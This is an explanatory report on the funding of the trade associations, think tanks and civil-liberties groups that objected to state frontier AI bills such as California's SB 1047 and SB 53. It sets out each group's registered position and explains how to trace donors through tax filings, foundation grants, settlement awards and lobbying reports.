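# Who funds the free-speech and tech-policy groups that objected to state frontier AI bills, and what the funding shows

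## The bills, the groups and three meanings of independence

A frontier AI bill puts duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind that run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have each passed at least one. Trade associations, free-market think tanks and civil-liberties groups criticised some of these bills, arguing in part that the bills violated the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Critics of those groups answered that some speak for the technology companies that fund them.

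That charge combines four claims: that a company gave a group money, that the group needed it, that the company influenced the group's decisions, and that the group would otherwise have taken a different position. Each can be true without the next. Testing the charge starts with what the bills required of developers, since a company would be paying to avoid those requirements.

### The bills

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the most demanding of the bills. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer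 had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

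Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that are just as dangerous, and that the bill applied "stringent standards" to even the basic functions of large ones. The message contains no free-speech argument.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which drops the ban on release and the shutdown requirement and relies on disclosure instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a very light-touch approach" in *SB 53* (2025). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model above the 10^26 line. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, comply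 with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be, and *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, stressed that it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

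According to the committee, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 during 2025 to meet opponents' concerns by removing independent audits due to begin in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes benefited developers, whoever had argued for them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

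Other laws soon followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act closely tracks SB 53. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

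Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) by another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *Show Your Work* (2026).

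Newsom signed California's SB 813 in September 2026, along with AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the two bills as setting up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

### The free-speech objection

The objection begins with the claim that computer code is speech, and that an AI model is code. The best-known precedent is a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without first getting an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him that source code is expressive and that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again, so the precedent is weaker than its fame suggests.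 Lawyers also dispute whether its reasoning applies to AI models, because programmers write and read source code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that training produces and nobody reads.

Reporting duties raise a compelled-speech issue because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In September 2024 the same appeals court held, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. States reply that companies routinely have to disclose information about their products, and that courts apply a less demanding test when the information is factual and uncontroversial. SB 53 falls somewhere in between. It requires developers to report facts, such as the date of an incident, but it also requires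 large developers to publish how they decide which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, which is closer to an opinion.

Licensing raises the issue of prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts presume such rules unconstitutional. If releasing a model counts as speech, a June 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to a prior restraint, because from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that requirement in *SB 1047* (2024) and denied in the same document that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The final version dropped the certificate but kept the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases.

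SB 53 imposes no such requirement before a release. New York makes a disclosure statement a condition of doing business, but this looks more like registration than permission, since the developer mostly has to supply names, addresses and owners. The prior-restraint argument was therefore much stronger in 2024 than it is against the laws since enacted. The part of the objection that still applies to them is compelled speech.

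AI companies gain if the objection succeeds, whoever makes it. A policy argument can defeat a bill, but the legislature can pass another the next year, as California did. A constitutional ruling lasts longer and applies more widely. A federal appeals court's decision binds the lower federal courts in every state the court covers, and a Supreme Court decision also limits Congress. Even a partial win could force states to justify each reporting duty under a demanding legal test.

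Every developer covered by the law would share that benefit, including those that never funded the group that made the argument. A company's gain from an argument is therefore not evidence that the company paid for it, but it does give the company a motive to pay, which is reason enough to look at the accounts.

### Who pays the groups

The critics of these bills fall into three categories by funding source. The categories don't reflect what the critics argued, and not all of them opposed every bill.

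Trade associations are funded by member companies, and their job is to represent those companies' common interests. Most are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechNet are trade associations, as is the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from many industries besides technology.

It is unclear which companies TechNet, a technology industry association, speaks for. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers with most at stake, both supported Illinois's SB 315, while TechNet objected to the bill's audits.

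The source of an objection also does not determine whether it is right. An early version of SB 1047 exempted a model from most duties if its developer could vouch for its safety before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the provision confusing, but its remedy was to remove the exemption, leaving every covered model subject to the bill's duties.

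Some think tanks, such as the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, get their money from some combination of foundations, individuals and companies. They are usually 501(c)(3) charities, which can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. An accusation of company influence is more serious against a think tank than against a trade association, because a think tank presents its papers as its own analysis. If company money shaped that analysis, readers have been misled about whose view they are getting.

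Donor-supported civil-liberties groups are 501(c)(3) charities too. The main examples are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which works on digital rights, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which works on free speech. The term "donor-supported" covers both a group with tens of thousands of members who each give $50 and a group that depends on four foundations. Some foundations' endowments come from technology fortunes, so a group can refuse company money and still depend on wealth from the same industry.

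Groups that backed the bills also have funders. Three advocacy organisations, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, and the same questions apply to them.

### What "independent" can mean

Groups that face this accusation usually say they are independent. The word has at least three meanings, and a group can be independent in one sense but not another.

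- **Financial independence:** the group could lose a funder, or a class of funders, and carry on.
- **Decision independence:** funders have no say in the positions the group takes.
- **Counterfactual independence:** the group would have taken the same position without the money.

A hypothetical think tank has an income of $4 million, including $2.4 million from three AI developers. Its staff choose its positions and no funder sees a paper before publication, so it has decision independence. But it lacks financial independence from AI developers because it could not replace the 60% of its income that they provide.

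Suppose this think tank opposes a frontier AI bill. If its director has spent twenty years writing against government licensing of software, it would very likely have opposed the bill even without the three gifts. It therefore has counterfactual independence on this bill, regardless of how it is funded. But if the director was inclined to support the bill and opposed it to protect the gifts, the think tank lacks counterfactual independence. A rule against interference by funders would not have helped in that case, because no developer had to contact the think tank to change its position.

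Conversely, a charity with 100,000 small donors could lose any one of them without financial trouble, but it might still let a company executive on its board vote on its positions.

Financial independence also depends on whether funders are considered individually or as a group. An organization that gets 5% of its income from each of twelve technology companies can withstand losing any one of them, but if it offends all twelve, it loses 60% of its income, as the think tank above would. A position on a frontier AI bill might offend a whole class of companies at once, so their combined share of an organization's income is often the one that matters.

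### Selection and influence

Suppose an AI company gives money to a group that holds a position the company likes. The money may have changed the group's position, which is influence, or the company may have chosen a group that already agreed with it, which is selection. Selection is an ordinary way to give. People who care about free speech donate to free-speech groups, and we don't usually assume that their donations shaped the groups' views.

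Money and positions would match whether companies fund groups that already agree with them or the funding influences the groups' views, so a match does little to show which explanation is right. More matches do not help much either. If every group with AI company money opposed SB 1047 and every group without it supported the bill, selection alone could explain the whole pattern. Both can also happen in turn, when a company picks a group for its views and the group later hesitates to change them.

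Funding still has effects when funders choose groups that already agree with them. The money pays for lawyers, staff and trips to Sacramento, and legislators may hear a view more often because companies like it. Such a group believes what it says and owes part of its audience to its funders. That is a fair complaint about money in politics, but it differs from the charge that the group takes positions because its funders want it to.

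Public records reveal more about some of the three kinds of independence than others. A nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, reports its income, which bears directly on financial independence, although the public copy normally omits donors' names. Evidence of whether a funder has a say in a group's positions would appear in grant agreements, board minutes and private conversations, few of which become public. Counterfactual independence concerns what a group would have done in different circumstances, which no filing covers. Which of the three can public records establish, and for which groups?

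## Establishing what each group told legislators

Funding can only help explain a position a group actually took, so the first step is to find out what the group told legislators. News reports and campaign websites tend to sort groups into supporters and opponents. Legislatures use finer categories, and a group may ask in its letter for something its category doesn't suggest. EFF, for example, criticised nearly all of SB 1047 but still filed as a conditional supporter.

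### Where to find a group's position

In California, the most useful record is the bill analysis, which committee staff write before a hearing. They describe what the bill would do, quote arguments from both sides and list the organisations that have filed a position. Staff write similar documents, called floor analyses, before the full Senate or Assembly votes. A contested bill has many analyses, and a group can change its position between them. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a page that tracks the bill's progress, has seven dated between June and October 2024.

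A group's registered position is the stance it files on a bill. "Support" and "oppose" refer to the bill as it stands. A group that files "support if amended" doesn't support the current text but would if the bill's author made certain changes. A group that files "oppose unless amended" opposes the current text but would drop its opposition in return for changes.

Groups also go neutral on bills they may still dislike. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) gave an example from outside technology in its yearly report on business legislation. It had opposed AB 2552, a ban on two rat poisons, partly because the bill let private parties sue. CalChamber became neutral after amendments of 24 April 2024 removed that right, although the ban remained. A registered position therefore applies to one version of a bill, and anyone citing it should give the date.

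Groups explain the reasons for their positions in their letters. Committee staff usually print only extracts, so the full letters are worth finding. Many groups post them on their own websites.

Testimony often records a group's position but not its argument. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July 2024, the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each and limited everyone else to a name, an organisation and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Transcripts do help to date changes to a bill. In another CalMatters transcript, Senator Wiener accepts a committee's amendments to SB 1047, including the removal of the exemption for developers who could vouch for a model in advance. A group's criticism of that exemption is therefore weak evidence of its view of later versions.

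### EFF's letter on SB 1047

EFF wrote to Thomas Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, on 26 March 2024 that it could not support the bill as written (EFF, 2024). It filed its position as "support if amended" and asked the senators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups an alternative to renting computing power from large technology companies. Taken literally, this request would have removed the duties on AI developers, which were the bill's main purpose.

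Many of EFF's objections concerned vague terms. The March version of the bill defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also listed several catastrophic harms and added other threats "of comparable severity". EFF asked who would decide which threats were comparable, and by what measure.

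Vagueness mattered more because the bill had criminal penalties. A developer could certify that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and EFF objected to punishing developers whose certifications turned out to be wrong. The bill gave developers 30 days to correct good-faith errors, but EFF pointed out that a problem might take longer to appear.

EFF also doubted that a developer could make a model safe against misuse at all, citing an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email can read like any other email, since the harmful part is usually the attachment or a linked web page. A model that only writes the text doesn't have access to that part, so a developer could keep it from writing phishing emails only by keeping it from writing any emails.

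The customer-identification rules raised a privacy problem because operators of large computing clusters would have had to collect personal information from certain customers, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. Operators would also have needed a way to shut a model down. EFF thought the bill set no clear limits on when officials could demand records or a shutdown, and feared that the state could end up controlling models that people were using lawfully.

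EFF expected unclear rules to favour rich companies, because only they could afford to work out how to comply. It also complained that the focus on future catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

None of these arguments relies on the First Amendment. The passage on shutdowns comes closest, but EFF based it on privacy and unchecked state power and never claimed that a model is speech. The omission is notable because EFF had backed Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption software.

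EFF wrote that asking developers to assess the risks of their systems "is good practice and should be standard", but it objected to the way the bill turned that practice into law.

EFF's position had not changed by 18 June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) heard the bill. The only organisations its staff listed under "support if amended" were EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. By then the bill no longer included the wording about a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but it still had the catch-all for harms of comparable severity and the customer-identification rules.

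Lawmakers amended the bill again in August. They replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and scrapped the Frontier Model Division, the regulator the bill would have created, according to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker. Both changes partly met EFF's objections. But the final bill also scaled back CalCompute, the part EFF liked. It called only for a group of experts to draw up a plan for the cluster, and only if the Legislature provided money.

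These changes pulled in opposite directions, so they don't reliably show what EFF thought of the bill that reached the governor. The June list shows EFF's position as "support if amended". Its final position has not been checked, and the late August floor analyses are the place to look for it.

### Chamber of Progress and the prior-restraint argument

Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Umberg's committee on 11 March 2024, arguing that the bill should target people who misuse models rather than people who build them. The bill required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. Chamber of Progress called ruling these out effectively impossible and predicted that the requirement would halt development.

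The prediction was based on a misreading of the bill. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in their analysis that a developer had to determine whether it could make the finding, and that one that could not could still train the model after putting safeguards in place. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the finding. The safeguards were demanding, and a company might reasonably have objected to their cost, but the bill did not require developers to prove a model safe before training it.

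Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies, because it treated new models more strictly than "derivative" models built on existing ones. Wiener replied that startups had nothing to fear, since the duties applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. That was a fair description of the market in early 2024, but the version before the Senate committee also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Smaller companies could have trained such models as training became cheaper. By June the bill had a $100 million training-cost floor, which largely answered the objection.

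Like EFF, Chamber of Progress doubted that developers could prevent misuse by others, expected the largest companies to benefit, and praised CalCompute. But it filed as an opponent, while EFF filed as a conditional supporter. They differed most on whether there was a problem to solve. EFF accepted that powerful models raised legitimate concerns, while Chamber of Progress dismissed the feared catastrophes as "speculative fiction."

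The March letter doesn't mention the First Amendment either. Chamber of Progress makes that argument on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which describes the bill as an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, "in this case, code". The page cites two Supreme Court decisions, *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, as establishing that programming language is protected speech, but neither case decided that. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown* concerned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Bernstein litigation would have been more relevant.

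Chamber of Progress's letter to a judiciary committee relied on competition and practicality, although a constitutional objection would have been relevant there. The group may have raised that objection with legislators in some other way. Still, the campaign page is weaker evidence of how much the free-speech argument mattered to the group than its prominence suggests.

### The coalition letters

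R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom are missing from the June 2024 list of positions on SB 1047. They expressed their views through coalitions.

The R Street Institute published an open letter to Wiener and the Legislature, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. The signers asked for substantial changes or for Wiener to withdraw the bill, a position between the Legislature's categories of "oppose unless amended" and "oppose". They named four problems: the requirement to vouch for a model before training it, the cost of compliance, the definition of a covered model, and the effect on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

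The signers had a good objection to the bill's definition, which would cover a company that spent more than $100 million training a model but not a rival that trained an equally capable one for less six months later. They also feared that the bill would make open-source developers liable for what strangers did with their models, and that it would gradually end open-source development near the frontier.

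The second letter came in August 2024, shortly before the final votes, and asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. NetChoice (2024) published it. Eight organisations signed:

- Bay Area Council, an employers' association in the San Francisco area
- Chamber of Progress
- Context Fund, which had published its own analysis of the bill
- Engine, which lobbies for startups
- NetChoice
- R Street Institute
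- Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another business association
- TechFreedom

The signers acknowledged that Wiener had accepted several amendments in good faith. They objected mainly that the bill still regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. They called the harms it aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" and expected its costs to drive investment away. The bill measured training costs by the average market price of cloud computing, which they said would be hard to establish because large customers negotiate prices and discounts. They also complained that some of its requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act, and that CalCompute had been reduced to a feasibility study.

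The pricing problem was real, since a developer near the threshold could not have been sure which side of it a model fell on. The complaint about misuse was weaker. The signers quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do, but by then the bill required "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard that means sensible precautions rather than complete control. The signers cited an analysis by Context Fund, one of the eight, to support their statement that many California technologists opposed the bill.

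Neither coalition raised the First Amendment. R Street's coalition warned of a "chilling effect", the term lawyers use when a law frightens people out of speaking, but it applied the term to research and development.

Signing the veto letter shows that an organisation opposed the bill, whether or not it filed a position with a committee. EFF and FIRE did not sign it.

### SB 53

SB 53 had fewer listed opponents. For a hearing on 11 September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed five organisations as opposed: the software industry association BSA, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more filed as "oppose unless amended": CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents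 market researchers.

All nine are business or trade associations. EFF, FIRE, NetChoice, R Street, TechFreedom and Engine are on neither side. Oakland Privacy, which had shared EFF's conditional position on SB 1047, supported SB 53.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet explained their conditions in a joint letter. They thanked Wiener for earlier amendments and then asked for more:

- duties that depend on the risk a model poses and not on the size of its developer
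- no responsibility for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified
- stronger protection for trade secrets and security information
- no special whistleblower rules for the AI industry
- more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents
- at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty

The first request would have widened the bill. The three associations complained that SB 53 ignored small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what a small company could do. Large developers stood to gain if their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements, but the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 also advised against basing thresholds on a developer's size.

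In the extracts that the committee printed, the associations supported their request about trade secrets by arguing that rivals, criminals or foreign governments might exploit disclosed information. They did not argue that disclosure would be compelled speech, or claim any other constitutional right to withhold the information. The extracts have gaps, so the full letter may contain such a claim, but the committee's staff did not include one in the extracts they chose for legislators.

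Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 considerably over the summer, but the main opponents kept the same positions. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had reported the same division, with Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed and CalChamber's coalition opposed unless amended. This apparent consistency may overstate their resolve, because the latest amendments had appeared only days before the September hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

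The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which verified positions on 9 September, gave a different official list, with eight opponents under a single heading. It included TechNet, CalChamber, CCIA and the Insights Association without mentioning their conditions, so they appear to oppose the bill outright. It left out Chamber of Progress altogether and did not list Anthropic as a supporter, although the Assembly committee quoted Anthropic's letter of support at length. Where the two lists conflict, the Assembly's is more reliable because it separates the categories and its staff also quoted the associations' own description of their position.

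### The positions side by side

The table gives each group's registered position on the two California bills, as recorded by the Assembly committee, and shows which groups signed the veto letter. "Not listed" means only that the group is missing from that list.

| Group | SB 1047 (June 2024) | Signed the August 2024 veto letter | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Yes | Oppose |
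| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Yes | Oppose |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | No | Oppose |
| CalChamber | Oppose | No | Oppose unless amended |
| CCIA | Oppose | No | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Oppose | No | Oppose unless amended |
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | No | Oppose |
| NetChoice | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| R Street Institute | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
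| TechFreedom | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Engine | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| EFF | Support if amended | No | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | No | Support |
| FIRE | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Encode | Support (sponsor) | No | Support (sponsor) |
| Economic Security California Action | Support (sponsor) | No | Support (sponsor) |

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet all softened their positions between the two bills, as expected, since SB 53 required much less. But BSA went from conditionally opposing the stronger bill to opposing SB 53 outright. BSA may have hardened its view, or the committee's staff may have listed it under the wrong heading, and BSA's own letter would show which.

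The table omits New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 because the groups' registered positions on them have not been checked. The relevant records in Illinois are witness slips, which organisations file for committee hearings to mark themselves as proponents, opponents or neither. In New York, they are the memos that groups circulate for or against a bill and the letters that the governor's office receives and keeps in a file called the bill jacket. For SB 813, they are the committee and floor analyses, as for any other California bill.

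News coverage is no substitute for these records. TechNet, for instance, is known to have objected to the audits in SB 315, but that objection does not establish whether it opposed the bill, accepted it or stayed neutral.

We also have not checked whether FIRE has ever taken a position on a frontier AI bill. The California documents show that FIRE was not on the June 2024 list for SB 1047, did not sign the veto letter, and was not on either September 2025 list for SB 53. They therefore don't support describing FIRE as an opponent of either bill.

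### Common errors

Some groups that criticized a bill did not oppose it. EFF criticized SB 1047 at length in its letter, but the subject line gave its position as "support if amended." Chamber of Progress did not list EFF among the bill's opponents on its campaign page, though it had good reason to make the opposition look broad. The label is also misleading on its own, because the bill EFF offered to support would have lacked most of what Wiener wanted.

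A group missing from a committee's list may still have taken a position. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list for its hearing on 2 April 2024 doesn't include EFF, although EFF had written to the committee's chair on 26 March. The letter probably came too late to be included, since the staff dated their web citations the same day. NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom weren't on the June list but were asking for a veto by August. They may also have written to the governor about SB 53 after the September lists came out.

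The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but appears on neither the support nor the opposition list for SB 53. Its absence doesn't show that it had lost interest in AI safety, just as EFF's absence doesn't show that it approved of SB 53. A group may stay off a list because it is busy with other bills, its members disagree, or it thinks its help isn't needed.

The number of names on a committee's list is also a poor measure of how many organisations had studied the bill for themselves. The Senate committee listed nine opponents of SB 1047 in April 2024, and the Assembly committee listed nineteen in June, but CalChamber wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The newcomers included associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, whose members are unlikely to train frontier models. Supporters may be overcounted too, since the Assembly's list for SB 53 has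 separate entries for Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, which appear to be one organisation under its current, legal and former names.

The last error is treating all AI bills as one subject. In 2024, California lawmakers considered SB 1047 alongside SB 942, on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and AB 2930, on discrimination by automated decision tools. A group might object to a labelling rule as compelled speech but not to safety tests for the largest models, or the reverse. Its positions on bills about deepfakes, chatbots and copyright may also differ. The signers of the veto letter called some of the Legislature's other AI bills a better approach because those bills would punish people who misuse AI. Counting the signers as opponents of AI regulation in general would therefore misrepresent their position on those bills.

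## Finding the funders in public records

The public copy of a nonprofit's Form 990 shows how much money the group received but normally omits donors' names. To identify the donors, researchers have to check the records of possible funders, which sometimes show payments to the group.

### The group's own tax return

Most tax-exempt organisations file a Form 990 every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which requires them to report their activities, finances, governance and pay. They must give a copy to anyone who asks, and several websites host copies. Organisations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less file only a short electronic notice, so a small group that signs a coalition letter may have no accounts to inspect.

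EFF's return for the year to June 2025 shows what an outsider can learn. EFF took in $21.6 million, according to 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*, a web page that summarises the filing. Contributions and grants made up $19.5 million of that, and investments another $1.4 million. EFF spent $25.8 million, including $10,000 in grants to others. The page names the board members and the best-paid staff, and gives the executive director's pay and benefits as $376,166, but it doesn't name any donors.

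A funding share is usually the money from one source divided by the group's total income for the year. The share can change from year to year, so the year used should be the one in which the group took its position. EFF had taken in $29.4 million the year before, so a $1 million gift would have been 3.4% of its income that year and 4.6% the next. EFF wrote its letter on SB 1047 in March 2024, so the $29.4 million total applies.

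Summaries like 990finder's are convenient but need checking against the filing. 990finder correctly gives the fall in EFF's income as 26% in one place, but gives it as 0.3% in another.

A trade association's dues can appear in two places on the form, so anyone adding them up has to check both. Nonprofit Issues' *Recording membership dues on the line for reporting gifts, grants and contributions* explains that an organisation counts dues as contributions if they support its work in general, and reports them separately if they buy specific benefits.

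Large donors appear on Schedule B, a list attached to the return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), an organisation normally lists everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public can list only those who gave more than 2% of its total contributions, if that amount is higher than $5,000. For EFF in the year to June 2025, the threshold would have been about $389,000, so a donor could have given $300,000 without appearing even on the confidential version.

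The public copy omits donors' names and addresses but must include the amounts they gave, unless an amount would clearly identify the donor. The amounts alone can sometimes show whether a group is financially independent. A group that lists one gift worth half its income, for example, depends heavily on that donor. If an online copy of a return omits the schedule, readers can ask the group for it.

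The funders of new groups are sometimes easier to find, because donors' names on an organisation's application for tax exemption are open to the public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

### How the rules depend on legal form

Charities have to give the IRS the names of their large donors, but trade associations and 501(c)(4) organisations do not. A 501(c)(4) exists to promote "social welfare" and can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Many advocacy groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), so a search that covers only one can miss much of the money.

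| Legal form | Names of large donors go to the IRS | Public can see the names |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity, such as EFF or FIRE | Yes | No |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity that usually has few funders | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | No | No |
| 501(c)(6) trade association | No | No |
| Section 527 political organisation | Yes | Yes |

Trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups had to report their donors' names to the IRS until 2018, when the IRS excused them. A federal court in Montana cancelled the change in July 2019 because the IRS had not first asked for public comment. The court did not rule on whether the change was a good idea. The IRS proposed it again, received 8,387 comments, and finalized it in May 2020.

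The IRS gave its reasons in *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). It said that it didn't need donors' names every year to enforce tax law, and that collecting them risked leaks because staff had to remove them from each return before releasing it. It acknowledged that names had been released by accident before. Critics replied that the names could help the IRS decide which groups to examine, and that asking for them later would warn a group that it was under suspicion. The IRS answered that a group already knows about an examination by the time anyone asks for its donors' names.

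Under this rule, groups like NetChoice no longer have to report their donors' names to the IRS, which makes it harder to catch a group that breaks tax law. The public couldn't see the names before 2020 either, although critics sometimes cite the rule as the reason nobody can see who funds these groups. Trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups must still report the amount of each large contribution, keep the donors' names on file, and give them to the IRS if it asks.

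### Searching from the payer's side

Private foundations are the easiest funders to trace. They file Form 990-PF, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. Their Schedule B is also public, so if a company gives through its own foundation, an outsider can often see both the company's contributions and the foundation's grants. After reading a group's own return, a good second step is to search foundations' returns for the group's name.

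The method has gaps. Some charities collect money from many donors and pass it on as grants, and their Form 990s list the recipients but can hide the donors. Some wealthy people, including several founders of technology companies, give through limited liability companies, which file no public return. Researchers can also count a multi-year grant twice if one source lists the whole award and another lists each year's payment.

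A company that gives directly doesn't have to publish the gift, and its tax return is confidential. But some large companies publish lists of the trade associations they belong to and the outside groups they support. These lists are good evidence that a payment or membership existed but weak evidence of its size, because many give no amounts or only broad ranges. Companies can also decide which groups to include.

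The groups' own websites may name sponsors, members or "partners", as Chamber of Progress does. These pages rarely have dates, and a company listed in 2026 may not have been paying in 2024. Archived copies from the months when a bill was before the legislature mostly solve this problem. A conference sponsor's logo may represent a few thousand dollars for one event, so it shouldn't count as evidence of regular funding.

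Court records show a source of funding that donor lists usually miss. When a company settles a class action, it may be impractical to pay everyone affected, because nobody can identify them or each would get only a few cents. With a judge's approval, the two sides can then send some or all of the money to nonprofits that work on a related subject. Lawyers call such a payment a cy pres award. The order approving the settlement usually names the recipients, and the amounts appear there or in later filings.

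Two Australian academics, Goldenfein and Mann, tracked gifts and settlement money from large technology companies to digital-rights groups. They found that some groups had long-term financial relationships with the companies. Their list of settlements includes cases over Google's Buzz social network and Street View cars, and over Facebook's Beacon programme, which revealed what users did on other websites. The Beacon settlement created the Digital Trust Foundation, which gave $100,000 each to the ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and $200,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

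Settlement money can't be read the same way as a gift. The company pays because someone sued it, and it can't threaten to withhold next year's award. A group that hopes for more such awards benefits when people sue technology companies, so it has little reason to go easy on them for the sake of that money. But the company helps negotiate the list of recipients and could try to keep its harshest critics off it. In the Beacon case, one of the new foundation's three directors was Facebook's director of public policy, and the appeals court still approved the settlement. Cy pres awards belong in a group's accounts as money from technology companies, but on a separate line from donations.

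California's quarterly lobbying reports show how much organisations that employ lobbyists in Sacramento spend on lobbying in total and which bills they try to influence. The reports don't divide the total between bills. If an association spent $60,000 in a quarter and listed SB 1047 along with twenty other bills, it might have spent $50,000 on SB 1047 or almost nothing.

The lobbying reports rarely identify who provided the money. Members of a temporary lobbying coalition have to disclose what they paid into it. But an established trade association generally doesn't count as such a coalition, so the members' dues that pay for its lobbying don't appear in the report.

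### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called a sponsor. The donor pays money in and takes the tax deduction immediately. The sponsor then legally owns the money, but the donor can recommend grants from the account, and sponsors usually follow the recommendations. Fidelity Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation are two of the largest sponsors.

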